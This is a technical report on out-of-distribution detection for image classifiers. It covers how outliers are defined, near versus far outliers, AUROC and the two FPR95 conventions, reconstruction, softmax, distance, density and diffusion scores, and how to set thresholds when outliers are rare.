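# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with generated near-distribution examples and layered detectors

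## What an out-of-distribution input is and how a detector is judged

Out-of-distribution detection is the branch of machine learning that tries to recognise inputs unlike a model's training data. It is needed because a classifier can only choose among the classes it was trained on. Bui, Amigo and Marks (2021) point out in *Generatively Augmented Neural Network Watchdog for Image Classification Networks* that a network trained to tell dogs from cats will label even a picture of a car or a kumquat "dog" or "cat". The output doesn't indicate that the label is worthless, and the network often gives it a high probability.

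A detector flags out-of-distribution inputs so that nobody acts on the model's answers to them. Bui and colleagues built theirs from a score for how unlike the training data an input is, a threshold on that score, artificial images that lie close to the threshold, a second detector trained on those images, and a fixed order for running the two detectors. Each part can help catch more outliers, but it usually causes more false alarms too.

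An in-distribution input comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, or outlier, comes from a different one. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detectors, found no formal definition in earlier work and supplied one. It requires that, for any share below 100%, some region holds more than that share of the outlier distribution and practically none of the training distribution. These distributions are over pairs of an input and its label, so a car is OOD for a collection of animal pictures because the pair "this picture, car" has probability zero there. A detector, however, receives only the picture. A wolf that looks just like a husky is OOD for a classifier of dogs and cats, but the pixels may not show it.

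A detector consists of a score S(x), which should be higher the less an input x looks like the training data, and a threshold τ. It flags x as OOD when S(x) > τ and accepts it otherwise. The score need not be a probability, and in some methods a lower score indicates an OOD input.

Anomaly detection and open-set recognition are closely related to OOD detection. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) say the differences lie mostly in how the tests are set up. Open-set recognition holds back some classes of one dataset, while OOD detection usually uses a different dataset. Anomaly detection also allows for a few abnormal examples hidden in the training data.

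### A new class or a new style

The car is a new class for the dog-and-cat classifier. Researchers call this a semantic shift. When an input belongs to a familiar class but looks different from the training data, they call it a covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night.

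An input usually counts as OOD only if it belongs to a new class, since a classifier should cope with changes of lighting or style. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several detectors, sets out this rule. Zhang and colleagues agree that a blurry picture of a dog should still be classed as a dog. But when they added restyled images to the in-distribution test set, most detectors did markedly worse, apparently because they reacted to style as well as class.

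Not everyone accepts this rule. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) count dogs and cats as OOD if they look very different from those in the training set, including breeds missing from it. In *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical image benchmarks, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) argue that detecting a change of style can matter as much as detecting a new class, because medical training data are often too scarce for a model to learn to ignore such changes.

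Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, a survey of detectors for networks of nodes and links, show that both positions can be right, depending on the detector's purpose. A graph of a known class from a new source is in-distribution if the aim is to find new classes, but OOD if the aim is to find material from outside the original source. Evaluators therefore have to define the detector's purpose before they can count its mistakes.

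### Near and far

Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, so they are harder to detect than far-OOD inputs, which plainly differ from it. But researchers define the boundary between the two groups in several incompatible ways.

*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark, puts a dataset in the near group if it differs from the training data only in its classes, and in the far group if it also differs obviously in style. One of its training sets is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. It counts Fashion-MNIST, which shows items of clothing, as near to MNIST because the two share "a similar background style", though a sneaker and a 7 look nothing alike to a person. Valdenegro-Toro, who cites the same benchmark, lists Fashion-MNIST as far from MNIST.

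Zhang and colleagues judged the thousand classes of ImageNet, a photograph collection, too varied to sort outliers by meaning, so they grouped outlier datasets by how well existing detectors did on them and called the difficult ones near. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) keeps this grouping. The grouping makes "near-OOD is harder" true by construction on ImageNet. It also changed where some datasets belong. For example, iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, was not in the far group in the first version of OpenOOD but is in it in version 1.5.

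Whether a dataset counts as near or far still depends on a choice, even when the distance is measured. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) computes four distances with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space, and uses a clustering algorithm to sort datasets into near, middle and far groups. When the training data are the CIFAR sets of small colour photographs, SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, falls in the middle group, although Zhang and colleagues call it far. SVHN is the most distant dataset by one measure, but it is only moderately far from the averages of the individual CIFAR classes, which moves it into the middle group.

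Other cases fit neither group well. Gutbrod and colleagues train a classifier to separate healthy people from Alzheimer's patients on MRI scans, and count CT scans of people from the same study as near-OOD. The labels are the same, so the usual rule would treat the CT scans as only a change of style. But loss of brain tissue shows up less clearly on CT, so the classifier's answers are likely to be unreliable. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) adds an "adjacent" category for outliers closer than the usual near-OOD ones, such as the same face with a different expression. A result for "near-OOD detection" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which two datasets were used.

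### Detection rate, false positive rate and the ROC curve

The detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags. Cai and colleagues write these as Pr(S > τ | OOD) and Pr(S > τ | in-distribution). Both rates depend on the threshold τ.

Suppose that 100 in-distribution inputs and 100 outliers pass through a toy detector whose score takes whole values from 1 to 5.

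| Score | In-distribution inputs with this score | Outliers with this score | In-distribution inputs above it | Outliers above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2 | 50 | 98 |
| 2 | 25 | 3 | 25 | 95 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 80 |
| 4 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 50 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

With the threshold at 3, the detector flags the 80 outliers and 10 in-distribution inputs that score above 3. The detection rate is 80% and the false positive rate is 10%. Lowering the threshold to 2 catches 15 more outliers but raises 15 more false alarms, a much worse trade-off than lowering it from 4 to 3, which caught 30 more outliers for 5 more false alarms. The false positive rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that are flagged, not the share of alarms that are false, which also depends on how common outliers are (the base rate).

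The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. Here it starts where the detector flags nothing, rises steeply through 50% detection at 5% false positives, 80% at 10% and 95% at 25%, then flattens towards the point where the detector flags everything. The area under the curve, the AUROC, is 0.9075 if straight lines join these points.

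The same number is the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random in-distribution input, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the outlier's score and S⁻ the other one. The table yields 100 × 100 = 10,000 such pairs. The outlier scores higher in 8,725 of them and ties in 800, and 8,725 plus half of 800 is 9,125. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 50%.

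AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, but a deployed detector uses only one. In tests on synthetic graphs by Cai and colleagues, a detector called GPN had an AUROC of 61.1%, somewhat better than chance. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the normal nodes, it also accepted 91.6% of the outliers, compared with 95% for random flagging. Even a detector with a high AUROC can miss some outliers badly. Valdenegro-Toro reached an AUROC of 0.97 with a network trained on MNIST and tested on Fashion-MNIST, using the uncertainty of its predictions as the score, but still found garments that the network classified as digits with very little uncertainty.

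A detector can also have the best AUROC without being the best on a single-threshold measure. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compares detectors for systems that learn by trial and reward, on nine kinds of artificial anomaly. For eight kinds, the detector with the best AUROC also had the fewest false alarms at 95% detection, but for the ninth it did not.

### The two meanings of FPR95

The most common single-threshold measure is FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. Its meaning depends on which class counts as positive.

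*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats outliers as the positive class, and this report does the same. The true positive rate is then the detection rate, and FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it detects 95% of the outliers. Other researchers treat in-distribution inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of the in-distribution inputs.

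The toy detector shows how much the two definitions of FPR95 can differ on the same data. Catching 95 of the 100 outliers requires a threshold of 2, which also flags 25 of the 100 normal inputs, so FPR95 is 25%. Accepting 95 of the normal inputs requires a threshold of 4, which misses 50 of the outliers, so FPR95 is 50%.

The choice of positive class can even reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a second detector catches 70% of outliers at a false positive rate of 5%, and 95% at a false positive rate of 40%. If outliers are the positive class, its FPR95 is 40%, which is worse than the toy detector's 25%. If normal inputs are the positive class, its FPR95 is 30%, which is better than the toy detector's 50%. The AUROC doesn't have this problem, because swapping the classes and reversing the score leaves it unchanged.

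Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, noticed that papers switch between the two calculations without explanation, even when citing one another. They proposed adding a subscript to FPR95, OOD or ID, to show which class counts as positive. Papers still use both definitions. Of two papers from May 2026, *What Information Matters?* (2026) defines FPR95 as the share of normal inputs flagged, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines it as the share of outliers accepted. OpenOOD's positive class has also changed, from in-distribution inputs in Yang and colleagues' version to outliers in Zhang and colleagues' version.

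Even when a paper states which class is positive, its FPR95 may follow the opposite convention. Gutbrod and colleagues declare outliers positive, but compute FPR95 at the threshold where 95% of the in-distribution data are correctly classified. Cai and colleagues also treat outliers as positive in their detection rate but count accepted outliers in their FPR95, although they define both measures. It is therefore safer to check whether the 95% refers to in-distribution data or outliers.

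### Autoencoders, GANs and the word "adversarial"

An autoencoder is a network with an encoder, which compresses an input into a much shorter list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds an approximation of the input from that list. Training adjusts both to make the reconstruction as close to the input as possible. If all the training images are digits, the list has room for what varies among digits and little else, so the network should distort a picture of anything different. The distance between an input and its reconstruction, called the reconstruction error, can serve as an OOD score. *Autoencoder Watchdog Outlier Detection for Classifiers* (2020) applies this idea to a classifier of MNIST digits. The method assumes that the network rebuilds new normal inputs well and abnormal ones badly. Salehi and colleagues warn that neither is always true. For example, a perfect copy of a normal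 image can have a large error if it is shifted by one pixel.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, also has two parts, but they are trained against each other. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the design in 2014. A generator turns random numbers into an artificial example, such as an image. A discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated images and estimates which are real. Training rewards the discriminator for telling them apart and the generator for producing images that the discriminator classifies as real, so when one improves, the other has to improve too. When training succeeds, the generator produces images much like the training data, but it often fails. Salehi and colleagues list unstable training, results that others cannot reproduce, and mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a narrow range of images. GANs are attractive for OOD detection because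 they can supply examples on demand, provided that someone can steer the generator to stop just short of faithfully imitating the training data.

"Adversarial" has two meanings in this literature. An adversarially generated example is the output of a network trained against another network, as in a GAN. An adversarial example is a real input that somebody has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model makes an error on it. Making one requires a model to attack but no generator. Both kinds of example can end up in training data. Hendrycks and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues, who used a GAN to make outliers near a classifier's decision boundary, and work by Goodfellow and colleagues, who trained on adversarial examples to make a network more robust. In training, a slightly altered photograph of a dog keeps the label "dog" because it still shows a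 dog, whereas a GAN image made to serve as an outlier is labeled "OOD", however lifelike it looks.

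## Scores that measure how unlike the training data an input is

Four common OOD scores are based on an autoencoder's error, a classifier's probabilities, distances between internal features, or the likelihood of the input under a model of the data. In their basic forms, none needs outliers for training, but each gives ordinary values to some outliers, for different reasons.

### Reconstruction error

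An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so it is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Suppose an autoencoder's middle layer holds only 10 numbers. The decoder builds every output from those 10 numbers, so all its possible outputs lie on a surface of at most 10 dimensions. Training lowers the average reconstruction error by moving this surface close to the training images. A new digit probably lies close to the surface too, so its reconstruction resembles it. A picture of a jacket probably lies far from the surface, but the decoder can only return a point on it, so the reconstruction looks little like the jacket.

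With f for the encoder and g for the decoder, the reconstruction error is

S(x) = ‖x − g(f(x))‖² = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²,

where x̂ = g(f(x)) is the reconstruction and i runs over the pixels. Some researchers divide the sum by the number of pixels or take its square root. This changes the scale but not the ranking of the inputs, so the AUROC stays the same.

An autoencoder's middle layer has to be narrow, because a network that could copy any input would reconstruct unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) points out that anomaly detection would then be impossible. In the tutorial's demonstration, a picture of a shoe among 10,000 test digits had the largest reconstruction error.

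In *Autoencoder Watchdog Outlier Detection for Classifiers*, Bui and Marks used the score to guard a digit classifier. They trained an autoencoder on 50,000 MNIST digits and measured its reconstruction error on 10,000 new digits and 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images of clothing. They call this the root mean square error, but they take the square root of the summed squares without dividing by the number of pixels. Each image has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, so the score ranges from 0 for a perfect copy to √784 = 28. It averaged about 2.4 for digits and 7.9 for clothing, or typical errors per pixel of about 0.09 and 0.28.

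Averages this far apart are encouraging, but they don't give a detection rate or a false positive rate, which also depend on how widely the errors vary around each average. Bui and Marks also warn that another image "may coincidently lie on the manifold", meaning the learned surface. They conclude that an alarm is enough to identify an anomaly, but that the absence of an alarm doesn't rule one out. The first claim is too strong, since an oddly written digit can also lie far from the surface and cause a false alarm. Bui later used a similar autoencoder as the first layer of a two-layer detector.

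Outliers near the surface can be common. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that a linear autoencoder, one that only multiplies and adds, reconstructs some inputs perfectly however far they are from the training data. For example, if the training points are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) and the middle layer holds one number, the network does best by storing the position along the diagonal. The score then depends only on a point's distance from the diagonal. The network reconstructs (1000, 1000) perfectly, for a score of 0, but reconstructs (2, 3), which is right beside the training data, as (2.5, 2.5), for a score of 0.5.

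Practical autoencoders are not linear, but many use ReLU units, which output zero below some cutoff and rise in a straight line above it. Beyond the edge of the training data, there may be no more units to switch on or off, and the network then behaves like a linear one. Bouman and Heskes found similar failures on images. They trained an autoencoder with a two-number middle layer on the digits 4, 5 and 7, then decoded points across that two-dimensional space and looked for outputs that the network could reconstruct well. One output resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. With the digits 0 and 1, they found a mixture of the two shapes with an error of 0.022, against at least 1.61 for the training images.

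Because these images were found by searching for them, the experiment proves that such blind spots exist but doesn't measure how often natural outliers fall into them. The failures appeared only in some runs, depending on the choice of digits and the random starting values. Some blind spots vanished after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. This variation makes the problem hard to rule out, because a developer who has only normal data cannot tell from the reconstruction errors on that data whether the network has a blind spot.

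### The highest class probability

A classifier already produces numbers that can serve as a score. For each class c its last layer outputs a value z_c, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_c(x) = exp(z_c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed flagging an input when its highest class probability is low. The score is S(x) = −max_c p_c(x), negated so that higher values indicate more unusual inputs. It requires no extra computation.

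The exponential function turns modest differences between logits into high probabilities. With ten classes, a logit that leads the other nine by 2 gives a probability of 45%, and a lead of 5 gives 94%. Only the differences matter, so an input that matches every class badly still gets a high probability if it matches one class somewhat better than the rest. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to an MNIST classifier, which assigned its chosen digit a probability of 91% on average. That probability is misleading as a measure of confidence, but real digits usually got an even higher one, so ranking inputs by it still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%.

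Outliers closer to the training data are harder to rank correctly. The same researchers trained a network to label the parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles. The AUROC was 80% when the outliers were words from tweets, but only 61% when they came from blogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's. The network gave its chosen label an average probability of 93% on the blogs.

Hendrycks and colleagues later measured how often the softmax score raised false alarms, averaged over several kinds of outlier. With the threshold set to detect 95% of the outliers, it wrongly flagged 34.9% of normal images for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 62.7% for one trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred.

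### Distance in feature space

The softmax function discards the overall size of the logits, and the logits themselves are a summary of a longer list of numbers, the features, in the layer before them. Distance scores use the features directly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature vector μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that describes how features vary around those averages. Their score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

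S(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

where f(x) now stands for the features of x. The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales distances by the usual variation. If one feature typically varies by 10 within a class and another, unrelated feature by 1, a deviation of 10 in the former counts as much as a deviation of 1 in the latter.

Lee and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on images of house numbers from SVHN, with thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of the CIFAR-10 images. The softmax score detected 32.5% of the house numbers, and the basic Mahalanobis score detected 54.5%. The Mahalanobis score's detection rate rose to 96.4% when they also nudged each input towards its nearest class and combined the distances from several layers of the network, using weights fitted on validation samples.

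The formula suits features that form an elliptical cloud around each class average, as a normal distribution does. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on a classifier's features and found that they did not follow a normal distribution. Their alternative assumes no particular shape. It first scales every feature vector to length 1, giving z = f(x)/‖f(x)‖, and then takes the distance to the k-th closest training example:

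S(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

With k = 50, for example, an input gets a low score only if at least 50 training examples lie close to it.

The two distances fail on different outliers. Sun and colleagues compared them on the same CIFAR-10 classifier, again with 5% of normal images flagged. The Mahalanobis score missed 9.2% of the SVHN images and 83.5% of those in Places365, a collection of scene photographs. The nearest-neighbour score missed 28.0% and 47.8%. Over five outlier datasets, the nearest-neighbour score missed 29.2% on average and the Mahalanobis score 37.9%, the reverse of their ranking on SVHN. The varying lengths of the feature vectors may partly explain the Mahalanobis score's weakness, since a later variant called Mahalanobis++, which *MahaVar* (2026) builds on, also scales them to length 1 before measuring distances.

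A distance score can only detect differences that the features capture. Classifier training favours features that separate the known classes, and an outlier can differ from all of those classes in ways that these features barely reflect. When Sun and colleagues retrained their network to pull images of the same class closer together in feature space, the nearest-neighbour score missed only 11.1% of outliers on average across the same five datasets. It still missed 38.8% of outliers from CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10 but show other classes.

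### Likelihood under a density model

A density model is a network that estimates how probability is spread over all possible inputs. If p(x) is its estimate at x, a natural score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D,

where D is the number of values in the input. The unit is bits per dimension, and a lower number means a higher likelihood. This seems the most principled score of all, because rare inputs should have low density by definition. Reconstruction error has no such meaning, as *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (2021) stresses: an autoencoder that minimises its error does not thereby maximise the likelihood of the data.

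However, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that density models can assign higher likelihood to outliers than to images like those they were trained on. The paper tested Glow, a model that allows exact calculation of p(x), after training it on CIFAR-10. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, while SVHN images of house numbers averaged 2.389 (lower means more likely). Since each image has 3,072 values, the log-likelihood of an SVHN image was on average about 3,300 bits higher than that of a CIFAR-10 image. The same thing happened with Fashion-MNIST as the training set and MNIST digits as outliers, and with two other types of density model. But a Glow model trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

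Hendrycks and colleagues tested detection with PixelCNN++, a density model that predicts an image pixel by pixel. Trained on CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 15.8% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, which is far worse than guessing. A threshold that detected 95% of the house numbers would also flag 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 images. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC on SVHN to 84.2%. However, the original score perfectly separated CIFAR-10 images from random noise drawn from a normal distribution, so the reversed score would rank every image of that noise as more normal than every CIFAR-10 image. On CIFAR-100 the AUROC was 52.4%, barely above chance, and reversing the score would not help.

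An input can have a higher density than typical training examples and still be an outlier. Suppose each training example consists of 3,072 independent values, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log density at x is then a constant minus ½Σxᵢ², which is highest when all values are 0. Σxᵢ² is about 3,072 for a typical training example, but only about 768 for outliers whose values have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The outliers' log density is therefore higher by about (3,072 − 768)/2 = 1,152, even though the density formula is exactly right. Almost no training examples fall in the dense region around 0 because it occupies so little of the space. Nalisnick and colleagues derive an explanation of this kind for a restricted form of Glow, in terms of the mean and variance of the data and the curvature of the model's log density.

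*Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) disputes how general the problem is. It attributes the backwards ranking to particular architectures and mainly to poor optimisation, and reports that a single multivariate normal distribution is competitive with modern density models on these datasets. This explanation may hold for SVHN, whose images are easy to tell from CIFAR-10's by other means. But better optimisation cannot fully solve the problem, because even a perfect density model can fail in the same way, as the example with 3,072 values shows.

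### Diffusion models and DUO

Diffusion models offer another form of reconstruction error. Training teaches such a model to remove random noise from images, and it can then generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. To score an input x, a detector adds noise to it, lets the model remove the noise, and compares the result with the original:

S_R(x) = average of ‖D(αx + βε, t) − x‖².

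Here ε is random noise, D is the denoising network, and α and β set the proportions of image and noise at noise level t.

Some outliers are easier to denoise than the training data. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, use a model of two parallel sheets of data to explain how this can reverse the ranking. The effect is easier to see in one dimension. Suppose the training examples are −1 and +1, equally often, and the outlier is 0. Under heavy noise, the two starting values can't be told apart, so the denoiser with the lowest average squared error returns something close to 0. Its error is about 1 for the training examples and almost 0 for the outlier. Under light noise, the denoiser returns −1 or +1, so the outlier has the larger error.

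For real images, the difference between the average errors on outliers and on normal inputs has two parts. One is the difference in how hard the two kinds of images are to denoise, even with a denoiser made for each. The other is the penalty for using a denoiser trained on different data, which always raises the error on outliers. Outliers can still have the lower average error if they are easy enough to denoise. This happened when the training set was CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and the outliers were SVHN images of house numbers. The penalty offset only 18% to 51% of the difference in difficulty.

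DUO adds a second signal, the sensitivity of the network's internal features to small changes in the noisy input. In the one-dimensional example, the denoiser's output changes fastest around 0, where a small push can tip the estimate from −1 towards +1. The outlier therefore stands out by its sensitivity even when its reconstruction error is low. Javid and colleagues measure this in a middle layer, because later layers can weaken or cancel the response. They push the noisy input x_t a small distance δ forwards and backwards along 32 random directions v_j and record how the layer's features φ change:

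r_j = [φ(x_t + δv_j) − φ(x_t − δv_j)] / 2δ.

The sensitivity score S_J adds up the strength of the three directions in feature space along which these responses are largest. DUO then rescales both scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on normal data and combines them:

S(x) = γ z_R(x) + (1 − γ) z_J(x).

The terms z_R and z_J are the rescaled scores, and the weight γ lies between 0 and 1. Javid and colleagues choose the weight, the layer and the noise levels without any real outliers. They pick the layer using rotated and flipped copies of normal images as stand-ins for outliers.

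DUO's AUROC averaged 89.7% across twelve pairings of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA, a collection of face photographs. EigenScore, which measures how uncertain the denoiser's estimate is, averaged 83.8%, the best of the earlier methods tested. DUO took 0.28 seconds per image and EigenScore took 9.48. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and SVHN as the outliers, where PixelCNN++ had ranked the images backwards, DUO reached an AUROC of 98.6%.

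DUO fell below its average when CIFAR-100 was the training set, with an AUROC of 65.7% for CIFAR-10 images and 54.4% for faces. An older method, DiffPath, reached 88.7% on the same faces. On a separate set of near-OOD pairings, DUO averaged 83.5% and EigenScore 79.4%. DUO also needs a diffusion model trained on the normal data, which may be expensive to build or impossible when data are scarce.

Other detectors also use the internal features of diffusion models. In *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots*, Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026) note that most earlier diffusion scores use only the denoiser's outputs, such as its reconstructions or the path it takes from noise to image. Their detector runs the network once on a slightly noisy input, summarises the features at one or two internal points, and measures how far these summaries are from their averages on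 normal data. Its strong results suggest that a few internal features contain much of the useful information. They also warn that the results of published comparisons can depend on which diffusion model each method used, how much noise it added and how much computation it used. Javid and colleagues did not compare their detector with this one, so it is unclear which is better.

### Outliers close to the training data

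A better score can correct a backwards ranking on house numbers, but outliers that closely resemble the training data remain hard to detect. In *RankOOD*, Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues (2025) report results for many scores on the near and far groups of the OpenOOD benchmark. The table gives their results for the softmax and nearest-neighbour scores, with the share of outliers missed when the detector wrongly flags 5% of normal images. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

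| Training set | Score | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | Near outliers missed | Far outliers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax | 88.0% | 90.7% | 48.2% | 31.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 34.0% | 24.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax | 80.3% | 77.8% | 54.8% | 58.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Nearest neighbours | 80.2% | 82.4% | 61.2% | 53.7% |
| ImageNet-200 | Softmax | 83.3% | 90.1% | 54.8% | 35.4% |
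| ImageNet-200 | Nearest neighbours | 81.6% | 93.2% | 60.2% | 27.3% |

The gap between near and far outliers is widest for ImageNet-200, but the benchmark's designers sorted those outliers by difficulty, so the CIFAR groups are a fairer test. The nearest-neighbour score does worse on near outliers than on far ones for both CIFAR sets, but the softmax score does slightly better on near outliers for CIFAR-100, so closeness to the training data is not the only thing that makes an outlier hard to detect. The nearest-neighbour score has a higher AUROC than the softmax score on far outliers for all three training sets, but on near outliers only for CIFAR-10.

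Denipitiyage and colleagues retrained the classifier to rank the classes consistently for normal images, and based their score partly on departures from that ranking. The ranking covered all ten classes for CIFAR-10, but only the ten highest and ten lowest places for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. On average over the three training sets, their method still missed 44.8% of near outliers and 32.0% of far ones. Catching more near outliers without more false alarms requires separating them more sharply from normal images, but none of the four basic scores is trained on examples from just outside the training data.

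## Choosing a threshold

If the scores of outliers and in-distribution inputs overlap, every threshold produces errors. Suppose that the scores of in-distribution inputs form a bell curve around 0 and those of outliers a bell curve around 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Three thresholds then give these rates:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
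| 2 | 50.0% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 15.9% | 0.13% |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 1 catches about five times as many outliers but flags more than a hundred times as many in-distribution inputs. Only a better scoring method can improve both rates at once. If the outliers' scores centred on 4 instead of 2, a threshold of 2 would catch 97.7% of them, and the false positive rate would stay at 2.3%.

The best threshold depends on how harmful a missed outlier is compared with a false alarm. Lowering the threshold slightly is worthwhile if catching the extra outliers prevents more total harm than the extra false alarms cause. With these two curves and one outlier per 1,000 inputs, the best threshold is 3 if a miss is about 18 times as harmful as a false alarm, and 1 if it is about 1,000 times as harmful.

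The harm done by misses and false alarms varies between applications. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, consider misses worse in medicine, because a false alarm merely sends a brain scan to an expert. But false alarms also take people's time. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the example of a financial transaction flagged as possible fraud, which someone may have to review by hand and discuss with the customer.

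### When outliers are rare

Suppose one input in 1,000 is an outlier, and a detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. In a million inputs, the detector flags 950 of the 1,000 outliers and 49,950 of the 999,000 in-distribution inputs. Only 950 of the 50,900 flagged inputs, or 1.9%, are outliers.

If the false positive rate falls to 0.1% and the detection rate stays at 95%, there are 999 false alarms, and 49% of all alarms are real. In general,

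share of alarms that are real = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f],

where π is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. For 90% of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.011%, or one false alarm per 9,500 in-distribution inputs.

Raising the threshold alone cannot achieve this, because it also lowers the detection rate. With the two bell curves above, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% catches only 13.8% of outliers. Out of a million inputs, it would catch 138 of the 1,000 outliers and still raise 999 false alarms.

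Benchmarks usually contain far more outliers than this. Hendrycks and colleagues used one outlier for every five in-distribution inputs. With that mixture, 79% of the alarms would be real for a detector that catches 95% of outliers and wrongly flags 5% of in-distribution inputs. The main tests of *OOD-RL-Bench* have equal numbers of anomalous and clean scores, which would raise the figure to 95%. Both papers report the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of alarms that are real against the detection rate. Unlike AUROC, this area depends on the base rate, so a good value on a balanced test set doesn't imply a good value where outliers are rare.

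### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC barely reflects performance at very low false positive rates. False positive rates below 0.1% take up one-thousandth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, so they contribute at most 0.1 percentage points to the AUROC. A detector that caught no outliers at rates below 0.1% and all of them at higher rates would have an AUROC of 99.9%, but would be useless to anyone who needed fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 in-distribution inputs.

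The same problem appears, less drastically, when the scores follow bell curves. To catch 95% of outliers at a false positive rate of 5%, the two curves must be 3.29 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 99.0%. To catch 95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, they must be 4.74 apart, which gives an AUROC of 99.96%. The false positive rate falls fiftyfold, but the AUROC rises by less than one percentage point.

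A detector with a good AUROC can still miss many outliers, even at a false positive rate of 5%. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested ODIN, a refinement of the softmax score, on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. ODIN's AUROC was 89.9% on SVHN, a set of house-number images, but with the threshold set to flag 5% of CIFAR-10 images, it missed 50.9% of the house numbers. At the same threshold, it missed only 4.3% of the outliers from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs.

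They also object to measures that allow a different threshold for each outlier dataset, such as the false positive rate at 95% detection, because nobody knows which outliers will arrive in deployment. They recommend choosing one threshold from in-distribution data or a separate validation set of outliers, then using it for every test set. When they chose ODIN's threshold using CIFAR-100 images as validation outliers, ODIN missed only 17.0% of the house numbers but flagged 19.6% of the CIFAR-10 images.

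Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose an additional measure, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It averages the false positive rate and the miss rate over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so a detector does better on it when there is a wide gap between the scores of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. But stretching the score scale changes the AUTC even if the ranking of inputs stays the same. A wide gap is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on unfamiliar outliers.

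### Fixing the false positive rate with normal data

A developer can choose a threshold for a target false positive rate without any outliers. The developer sets aside a calibration set of in-distribution inputs that were not used to train the score, then sets the threshold so that only the target share of their scores exceeds it. For a target of 5% and 1,000 calibration inputs, the threshold is roughly the fiftieth-highest score.

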